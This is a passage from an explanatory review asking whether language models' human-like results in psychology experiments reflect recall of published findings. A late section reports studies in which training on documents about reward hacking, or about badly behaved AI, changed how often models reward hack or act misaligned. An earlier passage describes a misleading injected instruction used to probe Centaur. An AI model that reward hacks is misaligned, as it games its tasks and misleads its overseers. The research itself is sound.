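On the harder tasks, the smaller models performed at chance, but the larger ones fell below chance when the cues conflicted. Guessing would not produce scores below chance, so the irrelevant cue must have been driving some of the larger models' answers. People show a similar dip when they have to respond very quickly, and Wang and colleagues compare model size to the time a person has to think. This is only an analogy, because it likens changes within one person over time to differences between separate models.

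The clearest evidence that word interference does not require a script comes from models that cannot hold a conversation. CLIP, for example, only scores how well a caption matches an image. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) tested it on 90 images of colour words in conflicting ink. CLIP chose the right caption 97.8% of the time when the captions described the word, but only 20.0% when they described the ink. SigLIP-2, a model of the same kind, scored 100% for the word and about 5% for the ink.

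CLIP may have seen pictures of the Stroop task in training, but it receives no instructions and has no participant to imitate. When scrambled nonwords such as "GRIV" replaced the colour words, about 78% of its choices matched the ink colour. CLIP could therefore detect the ink colour, but when it was shown a readable colour word, it usually chose the colour the word named.

Teker and colleagues traced this imbalance to the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent an image. They found the pattern associated with each word and ink colour, then subtracted one pattern and added another. Swapping the word pattern shifted CLIP's output to the new word in every case, while swapping the ink pattern worked in only 36.67% of cases. The word patterns were about twice as strong as the ink patterns and easier to tell apart. The method may underestimate the colour signal if CLIP represents colour in a more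 distributed way, but the results suggest that the word dominates because its signal is stronger.

Models that can follow instructions give more variable results. When asked a short question about the ink colour, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly on 60.0% of conflicting images. A longer prompt that told it to ignore the written word reduced this to 31.1%. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word drew attention to it. But the longer prompt also sounds much more like the instructions for a Stroop experiment, so paradigm recognition could have contributed. Across nine further prompts, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

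*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests for a less familiar human effect, in which a conflict interferes less with people's responses if they have just dealt with another one. Each image contained two coloured words, and the study measured the log-probability of the second word's ink colour. Twelve of the thirteen models showed the effect.

A memorised script for this adaptation would have to be quite detailed, but the adaptation also has a simpler possible explanation than human-like control. If the first word matches its ink colour, the model's first answer could come from reading either one. If they conflict, a correct first answer gives the model an example of naming the ink, which it can follow for the second word. The study also found partly separate internal features for text and colour, and removing one linked to conflict increased Stroop errors. Text and colour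 therefore do compete inside the network, whether or not the adaptation resembles the human kind.

### False memories of famous word lists

In memory experiments with word lists, a model may also have memorised the lists themselves, because they are famous. In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, people study related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake" and "dream", and often remember "sleep", which was not on the list. A model that has memorised these lists could accept "sleep" because people do, or reject it because it has also memorised that this is the missing word.

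In *CogBattery*, models accepted 45.1% of such lures, while people accepted 76.5%. The models were therefore not copying the human rate, but they may have recognised some of the lures. When the instructions warned about lures, acceptance fell by 5.3 percentage points in models and 4.8 in people. The warning would probably have made less difference if the models had already been checking for lures.

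The lower acceptance rate is also partly due to including models that could not do the task. A better measure of false memory is how much more often a model accepts lures than unrelated new words. This difference was 16.4 points in models and 45.7 in people. But among the 21 models that could reliably distinguish studied words from unrelated ones, it was only 5.8 points smaller than in people (95% interval for the gap −17.5 to 11.3). These models may show roughly the human effect, though recall of the published finding could also produce it.

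*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) used lists from Roediger and McDermott's well-known 1995 study and found a much weaker effect. The models judged 11.4% of the lures to be old, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words. Even if the models had learned the original result, they did not reproduce its size.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) shows that false memories of this kind can arise without any knowledge of the experiment. The study encoded all 24 published word lists with a model that converts text into numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. It counted a new word as remembered if its numbers were close enough to those of the studied words. With the threshold set just high enough to reject every unrelated word, the procedure accepted 58.3% of the lures. A lure such as "sleep" passes because it is close in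 meaning to "bed" and "dream".

The study compares the 58.3% with a human rate of about 55%, but the people in *CogBattery* accepted 76.5%, so the close match depends on which human experiment is used. The more reliable finding is that lures remained more acceptable than unrelated words across a wide range of thresholds. A language model could show this effect on the famous lists simply because it represents related words in similar ways. New lists with equally close associations would test this explanation. If it is right, the effect should be just as large on the new lists, whereas a model that had memorised the missing words would behave differently on the famous ones.

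## What does a fitted cognitive model show if the language model may know the published results?

Psychologists often summarise a person's choices with a cognitive model, a formula with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. One parameter might represent how much the person dislikes losing money, and another how fast they learn from rewards. Researchers now fit the same formulas to language models' choices and compare the results with those for people. A fit can condense thousands of answers into two or three numbers. It doesn't show where the answers came from, because a language model that has read about people's choices can produce choices that the formula describes very well.

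### How fitting works

To fit the model, researchers use a formula that gives each option a value and a choice rule that turns the values into probabilities, then search for the parameters that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose that someone can accept or decline a gamble with an even chance of winning *G* pounds or losing *L* pounds. Declining is worth 0. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, accepting is worth

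*V* = ½*G* − ½λ*L*.

Psychologists call λ the coefficient of loss aversion. A person who is indifferent between nothing and an even chance of winning £100 or losing £50 has *V* = 0, so 50 = 25λ and λ = 2.

People don't always choose the same way, so the choice rule makes the better option more likely but not certain. The usual rule is softmax, which in this case is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*V*)).

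The parameter β measures how consistently the person follows the values. If β is 0, every choice is a coin toss, and if β is very large, the person almost always takes the option with the higher value.

The table shows an invented example in which someone sees three gambles ten times each. The possible win is always £100. The last three columns give the probability of accepting for different values of λ, with β fixed at 0.1.

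| Possible loss | Times accepted | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | 9 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| £50 | 5 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| £70 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Log-likelihood of all 30 choices | | −32.6 | −13.5 | −24.1 |

The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the choices the person made. It is closest to zero for λ = 2, so that value fits best. A search over both parameters gives λ = 2 and β = 0.11. Researchers often divide the log-likelihood by the number of choices and drop the minus sign, which gives an average negative log-likelihood of 0.45 here. A lower value means a better fit, and random guessing between two options would score 0.69.

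### The same coefficient from a memorised rule

A language model's training data may include the finding that people weigh losses about twice as much as gains. Suppose the model follows a rule based on this finding and accepts a gamble only if the possible win is more than twice the possible loss. It will accept the gamble with the £30 loss, decline the one with the £70 loss and choose inconsistently on the one with the £50 loss. The fit will again give λ = 2.

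For even-chance gambles, *V* is above zero exactly when *G* is more than λ times *L*. The memorised rule and the formula therefore make the same predictions, so the search has not made a mistake. More gambles of this kind would make the estimate of λ more precise but would not show where that value came from.

Changing the odds can show whether a model has learned only a crude version of the rule. With a 75% chance of winning £50 and a 25% chance of losing £60, a person with λ = 2 values the gamble at 37.5 − 30 = 7.5 and should usually accept it. A model that only checks whether the win is twice the loss will decline. But a model that has learned the whole published theory, and can do the arithmetic, will accept, as the person does. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) make a similar objection in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, arguing that fitting prospect theory, the best-known theory of risky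 choice, to language models provides no independent test of the mechanism.

### Checks on a fit

Several checks can make a fitted parameter more informative:

1. **Fit canonical and novel items separately.** If λ is 2 for textbook gambles but close to 1 when the stakes are hours of work, the model may have tied its loss aversion to the textbook items. If λ stays the same, recall of those items can't explain it, although a script still could.
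2. **Predict trials left out of the fit.** This catches formulas that are so flexible that they fit noise. It does not catch a memorised rule, because a model that follows a rule consistently is easy to predict.
3. **Test whether choices depend on earlier trials.** In a learning task the computer draws the rewards at random, so no publication can say which option paid off in this particular run.
4. **Recover known parameters.** The researcher simulates choices with chosen parameters and checks that the fit finds them again. If the only gamble on offer is £100 against £50, for example, a person who accepts half the time fits λ = 2 with any value of β, so the data cannot determine β.
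5. **Compare the fit with a "reciter".** This is a rival model that always produces the published pattern and ignores everything else. If it predicts new choices just as well, the fit is no evidence that the language model did anything more.

The third check often uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which each option has a value *V* that moves towards the latest reward *r*:

new *V* = *V* + α(*r* − *V*).

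With a learning rate α of 0.5 and a starting value of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the value to 0.75, and a reward of 0 on the next trial lowers it to 0.375. Even if a language model has read that people tend to repeat rewarded choices, its choices would fit this rule only if it applied that knowledge to the rewards it had just received. That is much closer to doing the task than quoting an average is.

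*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is useful to compare against a simple model, one that repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability and ignores rewards. If a person repeats 90% of their choices, this model has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.33, far better than the 0.69 for guessing. But when it generates a whole sequence of choices, it doesn't learn to switch after the better option changes. Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is therefore a much easier test than generating the behaviour.

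### Centaur

Centaur replaces the formula with a language model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback. They trained the model to predict only the choices.

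The researchers held out 10% of participants for testing and also used experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows average negative log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Standard cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three options in place of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
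| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the standard models. The researchers did not have a standard model for every experiment, but Centaur beat the standard model in all but one of the experiments that had one. It also did better than Llama on five of six further paradigms, and the difference on the sixth could have been due to chance.

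The comparison puts the standard models at a disadvantage, as Namazova and colleagues point out. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, but here they were fitted with a single set of parameters for everyone. Centaur could pick up a person's habits from their earlier choices in the same session. When Binz and colleagues withheld those earlier choices in two experiments, Centaur only matched the standard models.

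Binz and colleagues checked for contamination with LogProber and found no sign of it in any paradigm. This suggests that Llama had not memorised the wording of the transcripts, which was unlikely anyway because Binz and colleagues had written them themselves. The check can't show whether Llama's training data included the published results. The magic-carpet, three-option and reasoning studies appeared between 2020 and 2022, before Llama 3.1 was released, so they may have been in Llama's original training data even though they were not part of Centaur's extra training.

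Knowledge of those articles can't be the whole explanation, because Llama could have learned from them too, yet it predicted people's choices less well. Articles also mostly report averages, whereas Centaur had to predict individual choices. Still, the extra training may have taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned.

### What do Centaur's predictions depend on?

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur needs to know what the task is. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed the text in three ways. The first version removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. The second kept only the past choices. The third replaced the instructions with a misleading one that began "You must always output the character J" and applied wherever the brackets that mark a choice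 appeared, whatever the rest of the text said.

Centaur beat the standard cognitive models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the misleading instruction. It beat them on two when given only the past choices. Centaur did significantly better with the full text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information they lacked. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions, but they say this doesn't invalidate the general approach.

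The results with past choices only do the most to undermine the comparison with standard models. The system had no information about whether people were planting trees or choosing slot machines, so it could not have been modelling how they did it, yet it predicted their choices better than theories built for those tasks.

Centaur's failure to follow the instruction to press J is harder to interpret. It was trained to predict what participants did, and the transcripts showed participants who did not always press J. A person asked to predict the next choice would also conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction. Removing the instructions is also inconclusive, because a line saying that a tree with certain leaves would have earned 50 points reveals much of the task.

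Xie and Zhu (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by separating the task information from the past choices. Centaur beat the standard models even when the text described no task, but did worse than those models on other tasks when the past choices were missing. Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to regularities in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat choices.

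Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They covered 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived each change to the text. If *k* is the number of possible responses, guessing has a negative log-likelihood of ln *k*, and the share retained is

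(ln *k* − score with altered text) / (ln *k* − score with full text).

With two options, for example, a score that worsens from 0.50 to 0.53 retains 0.163/0.193, or 84%.

| Text the models received | Average share retained |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words ("a shape", "some points") in place of what people saw and earned | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

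The last two versions also included a minimal statement of the possible responses. A negative share means the models did worse than guessing. Removing the instructions reduced the share only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing what people saw and earned eliminated almost all of it. Oh and Gobet report that Xie and Zhu's result for past choices held on the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

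This is good evidence that the models normally use the details of each trial. It is weaker evidence that past choices contain too little information to predict people, because the models were never trained on such stripped-down text. A model trained only on past choices might do much better than guessing.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, because the order of the trials carries no information. It changed them considerably in a task where each offer of money depends on the previous answer. A model that applied the same tendency to repeat in every task would probably not have shown this difference.

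The training helped less on new experiments. All 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on 18 unfamiliar ones.

### Letting Centaur make the choices

A model that predicts people's choices well might still behave unlike them when it does a task itself. Binz and colleagues therefore ran Centaur on three tasks, feeding its own choices back into the text. In the horizon task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. With six, trying the less familiar machine first is worthwhile. Centaur explored and earned about as much as people did, averaging 54.1 points compared with their 52.8.

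Namazova and colleagues looked at the same task in more detail. People choose differently depending on how many choices they have left, but Centaur did not reproduce this effect, and its choices did not improve over the six trials as people's do. The two results are compatible, because different patterns of choices can earn a similar average reward.

Namazova and colleagues also ran a task in which one option was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama switched more clearly, although it had been worse than Centaur at predicting choices in this task. Those choices came from a Rescorla–Wagner simulation with known parameters, so the prediction result is not direct evidence about people.

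These failures count against the idea that Centaur reproduces published findings. Such tasks are known for showing that people switch after a reversal and explore more when there is time to benefit, so a model that reproduced the findings should have done both. Centaur seems to have learned to continue a person's sequence of choices better than to produce a realistic sequence of its own.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur has not faced severe enough tests and lacks basic human limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that they found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. A news report on the site Kritik Bakis, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, says that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually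 manage about seven, and that the researchers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Digit recall is the stronger example because a model's reported times are not measurements. Like the digit results in *CogBattery*, Centaur's digit recall counts against both imitation of the textbook and a human-like memory.

Bowers and colleagues object more generally that prediction is not explanation, and that Centaur would offer little theoretical insight even if it passed such tests. Binz and colleagues give one example of how it can help with explanation. In an experiment on choosing between products, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simpler formula did not. They used these to improve the formula until it fitted about as well as Centaur. The formula then provides the explanation, because researchers can read and test it, and Centaur only helps them find the choices it had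 failed to predict.

### The replies, and a cheaper rival

Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, defended it in The New York Times (2025) by pointing to the third task it had played. People in that study predicted players' moves in economic games, and were more accurate when the players were human than when they were artificial agents. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for artificial ones. Binz took this as a sign that Centaur had learned something important about human cognition. That may be right, but a model trained on millions of human choices would probably predict human players better however it worked.

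The Centaur team does not seem to have answered Liu and Ding directly. *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (Live Science) reports that the team had not responded to its questions about the findings by the time of publication. The closest thing to a reply is in a later article, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). On new tasks outside Psych-101, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but does not show which parts of the text its predictions depend on.

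The same article finds that ordinary instruction tuning makes models slightly worse at predicting people's choices. If models matched people mainly because tuning had taught them to please researchers, we would expect tuning to improve these predictions. But the comparison is indirect, because predicting other people's choices differs from taking part in an experiment.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model needs Centaur's training to fit people's choices. They used the two-step task, in which people choose a spaceship, land on one of two planets and then choose an alien to ask for treasure. Language models that had no training on the task, but could look up a description of its structure, fitted people's choices almost as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant.

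A close fit on this task is therefore possible without learning from millions of human choices. Da Pelo and colleagues compare the wider mistake to concluding that an aeroplane flies the way a bird does because it flies. Their result also bears on recall, because a model that read about a task in training may already have the kind of description they supplied.

### Fitting a theory with finer predictions

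Loss aversion is a poor test partly because the expected number is so well known. Sun and colleagues chose a theory that also predicts something less obvious. It concerns choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, and gives each product the value

*u* = *a* × quality − *b* × price,

where *a* and *b* are the weights that the buyer puts on quality and price. According to the theory, people who see a purchase as a treat put more weight on quality and less on price than people who see it as a practical errand.

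Suppose a plain jam has a quality of 50 and costs £3, a fancy one has a quality of 80 and costs £6, and the weights are *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1. Both jams are then worth 2. Calling the purchase a treat might raise *a* to 0.12, which puts the fancy jam 0.6 ahead. But a model that had only learned that people buy fancier things as treats might add 0.6 to the fancy jam and make the same choice.

If the fancy jam's quality rises to 90, its lead grows to 1.8 with the new weight but only to 1.6 with the fixed bonus. Sun and colleagues therefore varied prices and qualities separately and measured how strongly the models responded to each.

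All twelve models that Sun and colleagues tested chose the expensive product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, and on average they were more than twice as likely to do so. The researchers could estimate the weights for ten models, each with five kinds of prompt, but only 26% of these combinations showed both predicted changes in the weights. Another 62% showed one, and 12% showed the opposite of both. If the researchers had measured only the choices, they would have concluded that the models were very similar to people.

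Longer reasoning helped when the prompt explicitly told the models how to think. When a prompt told four Qwen models to focus either on how the product would improve the user's experience or on practical trade-offs, they showed both changes, but only in their reasoning mode. Sun and colleagues note that this prompt is close to an instruction, so the models may have been following it.

They conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from those of people. They accept that a match would not have shown a shared mechanism, because other theories can predict the same choices. The conclusion about differences is also weaker because no people answered the same questions, so some of the mismatch could come from the prompts or from the theory itself.

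Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a theory of polite speech. A typical item describes a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks what the speaker would say to the baker. The options are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The theory gives each remark a value:

value = *w*₁ × informativeness + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × impression made.

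The last term measures how much the remark makes the speaker seem to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. A softmax rule turns the values into probabilities. The researchers estimated the three weights, the intended balance, and the consistency of the choices.

The balance runs from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative). In the original human study, it was 0.49 for people asked to be informative and 0.37 for people asked to be kind. Given the same instructions, the language models' balance shifted in the same direction, but much further. The fit can therefore detect a change the researchers made on purpose, which is a useful check on the method. The larger shift is also consistent with models following instructions more literally than people do.

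Murthy and colleagues tested the fitted parameters on answers they had left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random parameters. This shows that the formula captured regularities in the models' answers, but random parameters are a weak baseline. A stronger one would be a reciter that always gives the answers most common among people in the original study.

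The items also came from that study, published in 2020, so the models may have read both the items and the results. The left-out answers do not address this, because they were to items of the same kind. Refitting the parameters to new situations, with new human data, would be a better test. Murthy and colleagues also note that a formula this complex may not give stable estimates, and that the goals that describe human politeness may not best describe a language model.

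## Can a memorised effect and a genuine one be told apart at all?

Novel items, disguises and fitted formulas all need an observation that the rival explanations predict differently. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that simulations of social behaviour may offer no such observation. If the training text describes an experiment and its outcome, a model that produces the outcome may be behaving as people do or copying the behaviour it has read about.

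Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they give every possible result the same probability, so that no amount of behavioural data can favour either.

The argument is hard to answer because contamination can explain most new findings too. If an effect survives new content, the model may have learned a general rule, and if it survives a disguise, the model may have recognised the experiment's structure. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that replacing the words with unusual symbols would prevent that recognition. A completely new game would, but researchers would then need a new theory of how people play it and evidence that models play it the same way. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem intractable unless researchers control the training text.

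An explanation that fits any result gains little support from the one that occurs. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes. A human-like process predicts one of them with a probability of 0.7, while a leakage explanation that could fit all four gives each a probability of 0.25. If the predicted outcome occurs, the odds in favour of the human-like process increase by a factor of 2.8 (0.7/0.25). A sceptic can avoid this disadvantage only by saying in advance what the model has learned, which makes the leakage explanation testable.

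### Models that agree on a name

Barrie and Törnberg were responding to *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), which reported that groups of language models develop shared conventions. The study used the naming game, in which players meet in random pairs and each picks a word. In the main version, 24 copies of the same model chose from ten letters. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy had access only to its own last five rounds, and the prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

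With all four models that the researchers tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. Groups of 200 did so too. The researchers also reported two less obvious results:

- **Collective bias.** Some letters won more often than others, even when individual copies had no initial preference. In a game with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round, which is consistent with chance, but 56.3% of the time by its third.
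- **Tipping points.** A minority that always used the other letter could overturn an established convention. The minority had to make up 2% of the group in one case and 67% in another, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg objected first that after a match, the researchers' software cut a player's list of words to the one that had matched, which made later matches more likely. Their second objection was leakage. To test for it, they described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, but fewer correctly predicted that the whole group would converge.

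In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended the rule about matched words as a standard part of the naming game and argued that the models' answers did not explain the results. The models described a two-player game, and when the researchers asked directly, every model tested said in all five attempts that it was playing a single opponent. The models advised sticking with the first word that worked, but if every pair did this, different pairs would stick with different words and the group would never agree.

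Data from the original study support this part of the reply. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 70B almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. These habits alone cannot produce a consensus. When a player who chose Q meets one who chose M, both switch, so the number of players using each letter stays the same. The group can converge only if players also take earlier rounds into account.

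For example, a player could do this by choosing the letter it has seen most often. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that even if the models had learned from text to repeat a successful choice, this strategy is also a natural inference from the prompt, which rewards matching. This part of the dispute is about whether a sensible response to the rules counts as leakage.

The collective bias is harder to attribute to the literature, because no earlier publication reports that Llama comes to prefer M to Q. In some Llama 3.1 groups, players abandoned an established letter for a stronger one even when there was no committed minority. These results are good evidence that the groups were not just repeating a published outcome, but they are not evidence of a human-like process. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest that the bias may be specific to language models.

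The reply also accepts that leakage could be a serious problem for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the researchers' informal tests in early 2024, most models' responses attributed their choices to the existing literature. Unlike the naming game, the ultimatum game has a well-known human result to copy, and games of this type had the highest recognition rate in *The PIMMUR Principles*.

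### GPT-4o changes its rating of Putin

People who write an essay in favour of a view they oppose often move towards that view afterwards. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. They can reduce this discomfort by changing their beliefs. The shift is larger when people think they chose to write the essay, and sometimes appears only then, because people who had no choice can attribute the essay to the order they received.

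*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4o shows the same pattern. In the first study, the model wrote one essay in each of 150 conversations: 50 in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 controls about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four seven-point scales. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", but its ratings still followed the essay. The two Putin groups differed by 3.78 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

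The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions, and varied the model's apparent freedom. In the free-choice prompt, the researchers told the model that it could choose which essay to write, but that they needed more of one kind. In the other prompt, they insisted on one kind. The table shows how far the average rating moved from the average after a control essay with the same type of instruction, measured in standard deviations of all the study's ratings.

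| Instruction | Shift after a favourable essay | Shift after an unfavourable essay | Difference between the two groups (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | +0.95 | −0.81 | 3.23 |
| Free choice | +1.24 | −1.09 | 4.18 |

Human effects are much smaller. In *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, for example, people's attitudes shifted by 0.55 standard deviations after the essay. But *d* exaggerates the contrast if repeated conversations with one model vary less than a group of people does. A shift of one scale point gives a *d* of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but a *d* of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 2. The human shift was still present about a week later, whereas GPT-4o's shift could not have carried over to a new conversation because the researchers had turned off ChatGPT's memory.

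The total gap between the favourable and unfavourable groups was 1.76 without choice and 2.32 with it, so about three quarters of the effect was present when the model had no choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual in people. They suggest that part of the shift is a "context window effect", in which favourable text earlier in a conversation makes favourable text more likely later on. But they argue that this cannot explain why free choice increased the shift, and conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self.

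Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) dispute this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study three times, and in some conversations they supplied the essay themselves. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay whether the model or the user had written it. The same happened when the researchers put the whole exchange into one message and labelled the essay as either the model's or the user's. A model has no need to justify an essay it did not write, so the basic effect does not require dissonance.

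These experiments did not test the effect of free choice, which was the main evidence for a sense of self. Cummins and colleagues argue that small changes in wording often have large and surprising effects on language models. The two sets of instructions did differ in more than choice; for example, only the no-choice version contained "I insist". But free choice strengthened the effect by similar amounts in both directions, 0.29 for favourable essays and 0.27 for unfavourable ones. An arbitrary effect of wording would be less likely to produce such similar increases.

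The model may also have used the instruction as evidence about the writer's views. Someone who freely writes an essay praising Putin probably likes him more than someone who writes the same essay under orders. A model that had learned this from ordinary text would give more extreme ratings after a free choice, even without any discomfort or any descriptions of dissonance experiments in its training text. This resembles Daniel Bem's theory of self-perception, that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour. Researchers could test this explanation by describing another person who writes the essay freely or under orders, and asking the model to predict that person's rating.

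In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

### Did GPT-4o recognise the experiment?

Neither Lehr and colleagues, in the original two studies, nor Cummins and colleagues, in their three repetitions, asked GPT-4o about the purpose of the experiment. Lehr and colleagues included the instruction to ignore the essay because they were concerned that the model might infer from their request for a favourable essay that they liked Putin, and might try to please them. A model could follow that instruction and still recognise a dissonance experiment.

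The omission matters because the researchers described GPT-4o as "an unsuspecting participant", as quoted in Hidden Brain's *Brain Waves*. Their free-choice wording is typical of dissonance experiments with people, so it could help a well-read participant recognise the paradigm. The result that best distinguishes dissonance from a simple effect of context is therefore also the result to expect from a model following a memorised script for the experiment.

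A script cannot easily explain the rest of the data. According to the textbook account, attitudes should change little without choice, but GPT-4o's ratings changed a great deal even then. The essay's tone may explain most of the change, and a script or an inference about the writer may explain a smaller part.

A later study suggests that models do not automatically reproduce famous dissonance results. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) ran three classic experiments on simulated people controlled by a language model. Some followed decision procedures based on psychological theories, while a "Minimal" version had no such procedure and showed no change in attitude in any condition. Knowledge of the experiments was evidently not enough to produce the effect in that set-up. The result also suggests that GPT-4o's shift may depend heavily on how researchers present the task.

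### How a description can become behaviour

The sceptical argument assumes that a model can read about a behaviour and then display it. Berglund and colleagues showed this in *Taken out of context* (2023). They gave a language model extra training on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) notes that the training contained no examples of the behaviour, so the model could not have copied a memorised reply.

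A model trained on the statement "people's estimates move towards the first number" could learn to produce such estimates without seeing any test items. This process, called out-of-context reasoning, is a possible origin for a script. Searches for memorised questions would not detect it.

The connection can also work in the other direction, from behaviour to a description or name. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to choose risky options went on to describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reports a result closer to paradigm recognition. GPT-4o was trained on the names of fictional chatbots and descriptions of their behaviour, then shown typical replies from one of them. It correctly inferred the name of at least one chatbot. A model that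 has only read a description of an experiment might similarly identify the experiment from its procedure.

Two further studies tested whether descriptions can change more general behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. The documents did not demonstrate the behaviour, but training on them could make it either more or less common.

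In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, in the first stage of training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

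These experiments show that descriptions of chatbots and AI systems can cause behaviour, but the psychological literature mostly describes people. A model might apply descriptions of people to itself because it has learned to write as people do, or it might treat them as facts about somebody else. None of these studies tested which. The difference between descriptions of people and of AI may also matter less over time, because later models can learn from articles that report anchoring or dissonance in language models. A future model could then show an effect partly because researchers reported it in an earlier one.

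### When does a copied bias become the model's own?

An effect can be learned and still be genuine. The Stroop effect in people depends on years of reading practice, but nobody concludes that people are imitating it. Scientific findings can also change human behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that game theory predicts. They also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that the concepts of social science become part of the practices they describe.

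In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object to dismissing models as "just" next-token predictors. They argue that critics should specify which capacities the models lack and provide evidence. By the same standard, a critic who claims that a bias is "just" leakage should be able to say what a model with a genuine bias would do that a model with a copied one would not.

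One possible answer is that a genuine bias should appear in a wider range of situations. Consider three models that have all read about anchoring:

- Model A shifts its estimate only on the famous question about African countries in the United Nations.
- Model B shifts its estimates whenever a prompt resembles an anchoring experiment.
- Model C also shifts them when it values houses or estimates repair costs, with no experiment in sight.

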